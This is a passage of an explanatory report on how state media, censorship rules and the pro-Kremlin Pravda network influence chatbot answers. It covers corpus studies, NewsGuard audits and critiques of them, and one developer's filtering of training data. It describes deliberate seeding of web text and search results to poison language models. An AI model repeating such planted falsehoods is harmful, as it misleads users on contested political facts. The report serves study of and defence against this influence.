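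For their sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index of Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press was, the more the models' local-language answers tended to favour its government compared with their English answers. According to the DeepLearning.AI summary, Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time for the group of countries with the least free media, and 54% of the time for the group with the freest.

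Questions about China and the United States in the same languages did not show this pattern, so these languages do not simply make a model more complimentary about every country. The result is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages and how well models write in them.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each language's web text comes from state media. The study searched FineWeb, a large open corpus, for pages from state media websites. Its definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The last column of the table multiplies the study's figure for all state media by the share that came from state-controlled outlets.

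| | State media, share of all pages | State-controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | at most 1.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | at most 0.2% |

A high share of state media does not necessarily mean propaganda, as the Norwegian figure shows. The controlled outlets may also belong to a foreign government. Li and colleagues count Radio Free Asia and the other US government broadcasters as state-controlled because the database they used reclassified them in 2025.

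The Chinese figure is compatible with the much higher 1.64% in CulturaX because the two studies counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues searched for the state's wording on any site. Only about an eighth of the matches Waight and colleagues found were on known government or news sites.

Controlled outlets accounted for 39% of English-language state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of the English corpus to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after mid-2024 to publishers, most of them independent, that blocked web crawlers. Waight and colleagues note a related imbalance in that state outlets seldom charge readers,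 while many independent newspapers need subscribers.

Language only roughly predicts what a particular model will say. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested four models built on Google's Gemma 3, some adapted for Ukrainian users and one for Russian users, on ten disputed claims about the Russia-Ukraine war. When asked in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian narratives least, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly. Adapting a model for a country's users does not necessarily give it their view of a war.

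### Media control and censorship rules

China's government controls its newspapers to influence human readers. The influence found in GPT and Claude is a by-product of American companies collecting the text. China also regulates chatbots directly, requiring the companies that provide them to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. These rules apply to companies that operate in China, whatever their training data contain.

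Liu and colleagues asked ten models for help with political activities in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country, changing only the place. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the place was China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilise people than requests to express an opinion, even if the purpose was a peaceful show of support for the government. Exposure to state news alone would do little to explain refusals to help with a pro-government rally, which are easier to explain if developers were worried about any kind of organised crowd.

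The two kinds of influence are hard to separate in a Chinese model. When Waight and colleagues compared Chinese-language answers from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, DeepSeek's were more favourable to China for 99% of the questions. Language can't explain the gap, because both models answered in Chinese, but differences in the developers' legal obligations, training data and post-training could. Liu and colleagues likewise say they can't tell from their experiments which stage of development produced the refusals. Censorship also affects foreign models indirectly, because criticism that officials delete from the Chinese web is no longer available to offset state media in any developer's training data.

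### The Pravda network

A government could also publish text specifically to influence chatbots, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". Most of the debate about it concerns Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network of websites. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, March 2025) described the network as about 150 sites that republished material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. A month earlier, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers.

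*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) describes a Moscow-based network that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. As evidence of intent, Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

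According to the AI Incident Database, NewsGuard tested every chatbot on 15 false claims, putting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. Of the 450 responses, about 151 repeated the claim, 217 debunked it and 82 gave no answer. The 33% is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see because it includes the third kind of request. A chatbot that writes a false article on demand has weak safeguards, but it may not have learned the falsehood from Pravda.

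*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reports a much smaller effect. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Britain and Switzerland, for a total of 416 responses. Only 21 responses (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 (8%), but only four used them to support a falsehood. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get around safeguards, and for counting some claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

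They blamed "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, leaving the chatbot without a better source than Pravda to cite. All 34 responses with Pravda links came from prompts about very specific claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims.

But data voids and deliberate seeding can work together. An invented story has no reliable coverage until somebody debunks it, so a network that keeps inventing or spreading new stories will often be the only source on a topic. One would therefore also expect successful seeding to produce Pravda links only on obscure topics. The article gives better evidence against the size of the effect NewsGuard reported than against the existence of seeding. The 5% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from 13 prompts asked many times and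 a different 13 might have given another result.

A later NewsGuard test suggests that the problem persists. In *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) asked the free version of Claude about ten recent pro-Kremlin falsehoods. Claude repeated them in 3 of 20 responses (15%) to prompts like those a typical user might write, citing Russian state-affiliated sources each time. NewsGuard calls this a sharp increase, because Claude cited such sources in only 4% of responses to similar prompts in earlier audits. With only 20 responses, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

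### Learned in training or found by search

Claude's citations suggest that it found the false claims through live search. The claims spread between January and April 2026, and NewsGuard tested Claude on them in late April, which left little time for them to enter its training data. In one response, Claude repeated a claim that 450 Ukrainians die each month crossing the Tisza river to avoid the draft. It linked to a Pravda site and an older article from the Russian state outlet RT, which gave a total of 45 deaths.

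NewsGuard's 33% figure does not separate the two routes, and Sadeghi and Blachez mention both search results and web crawlers. An auditor could separate them by asking the same questions with search switched off. Pravda text may also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network.

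A chatbot that searches can show its sources, and its developer can block a website at once. Text learned in training influences answers without a link to its source, and removing a site from the next corpus does not change models already in use. But search also means that a new story can change answers within days, without retraining. Li and colleagues tested the effect of retrieval on answers about territorial disputes. When they gave models articles from one country's state media, the answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly if the articles were in English and meant for foreign readers.

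Publicity about the Pravda network may raise its position in search results. Marc Faddoul, who directs the non-profit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the sites often link to them, and search engines tend to rank a page higher when more pages link to it.

At least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde, has tried to keep such material out of training. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes its model for 34 European languages. Tilde removed sites covered by EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, as the law required. It still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so it sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

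Deleting pages by topic can catch propaganda that has spread to unrelated websites, which a list of banned sites would miss. But it also deletes what independent Russian-language journalists and historians write about the war, just as C4's block list deleted inoffensive pages about same-sex marriage. The model then has fewer Russian-language sources of any kind to draw on when it answers a question in Russian about the war, and a chatbot with search may fill the gap from the live web.
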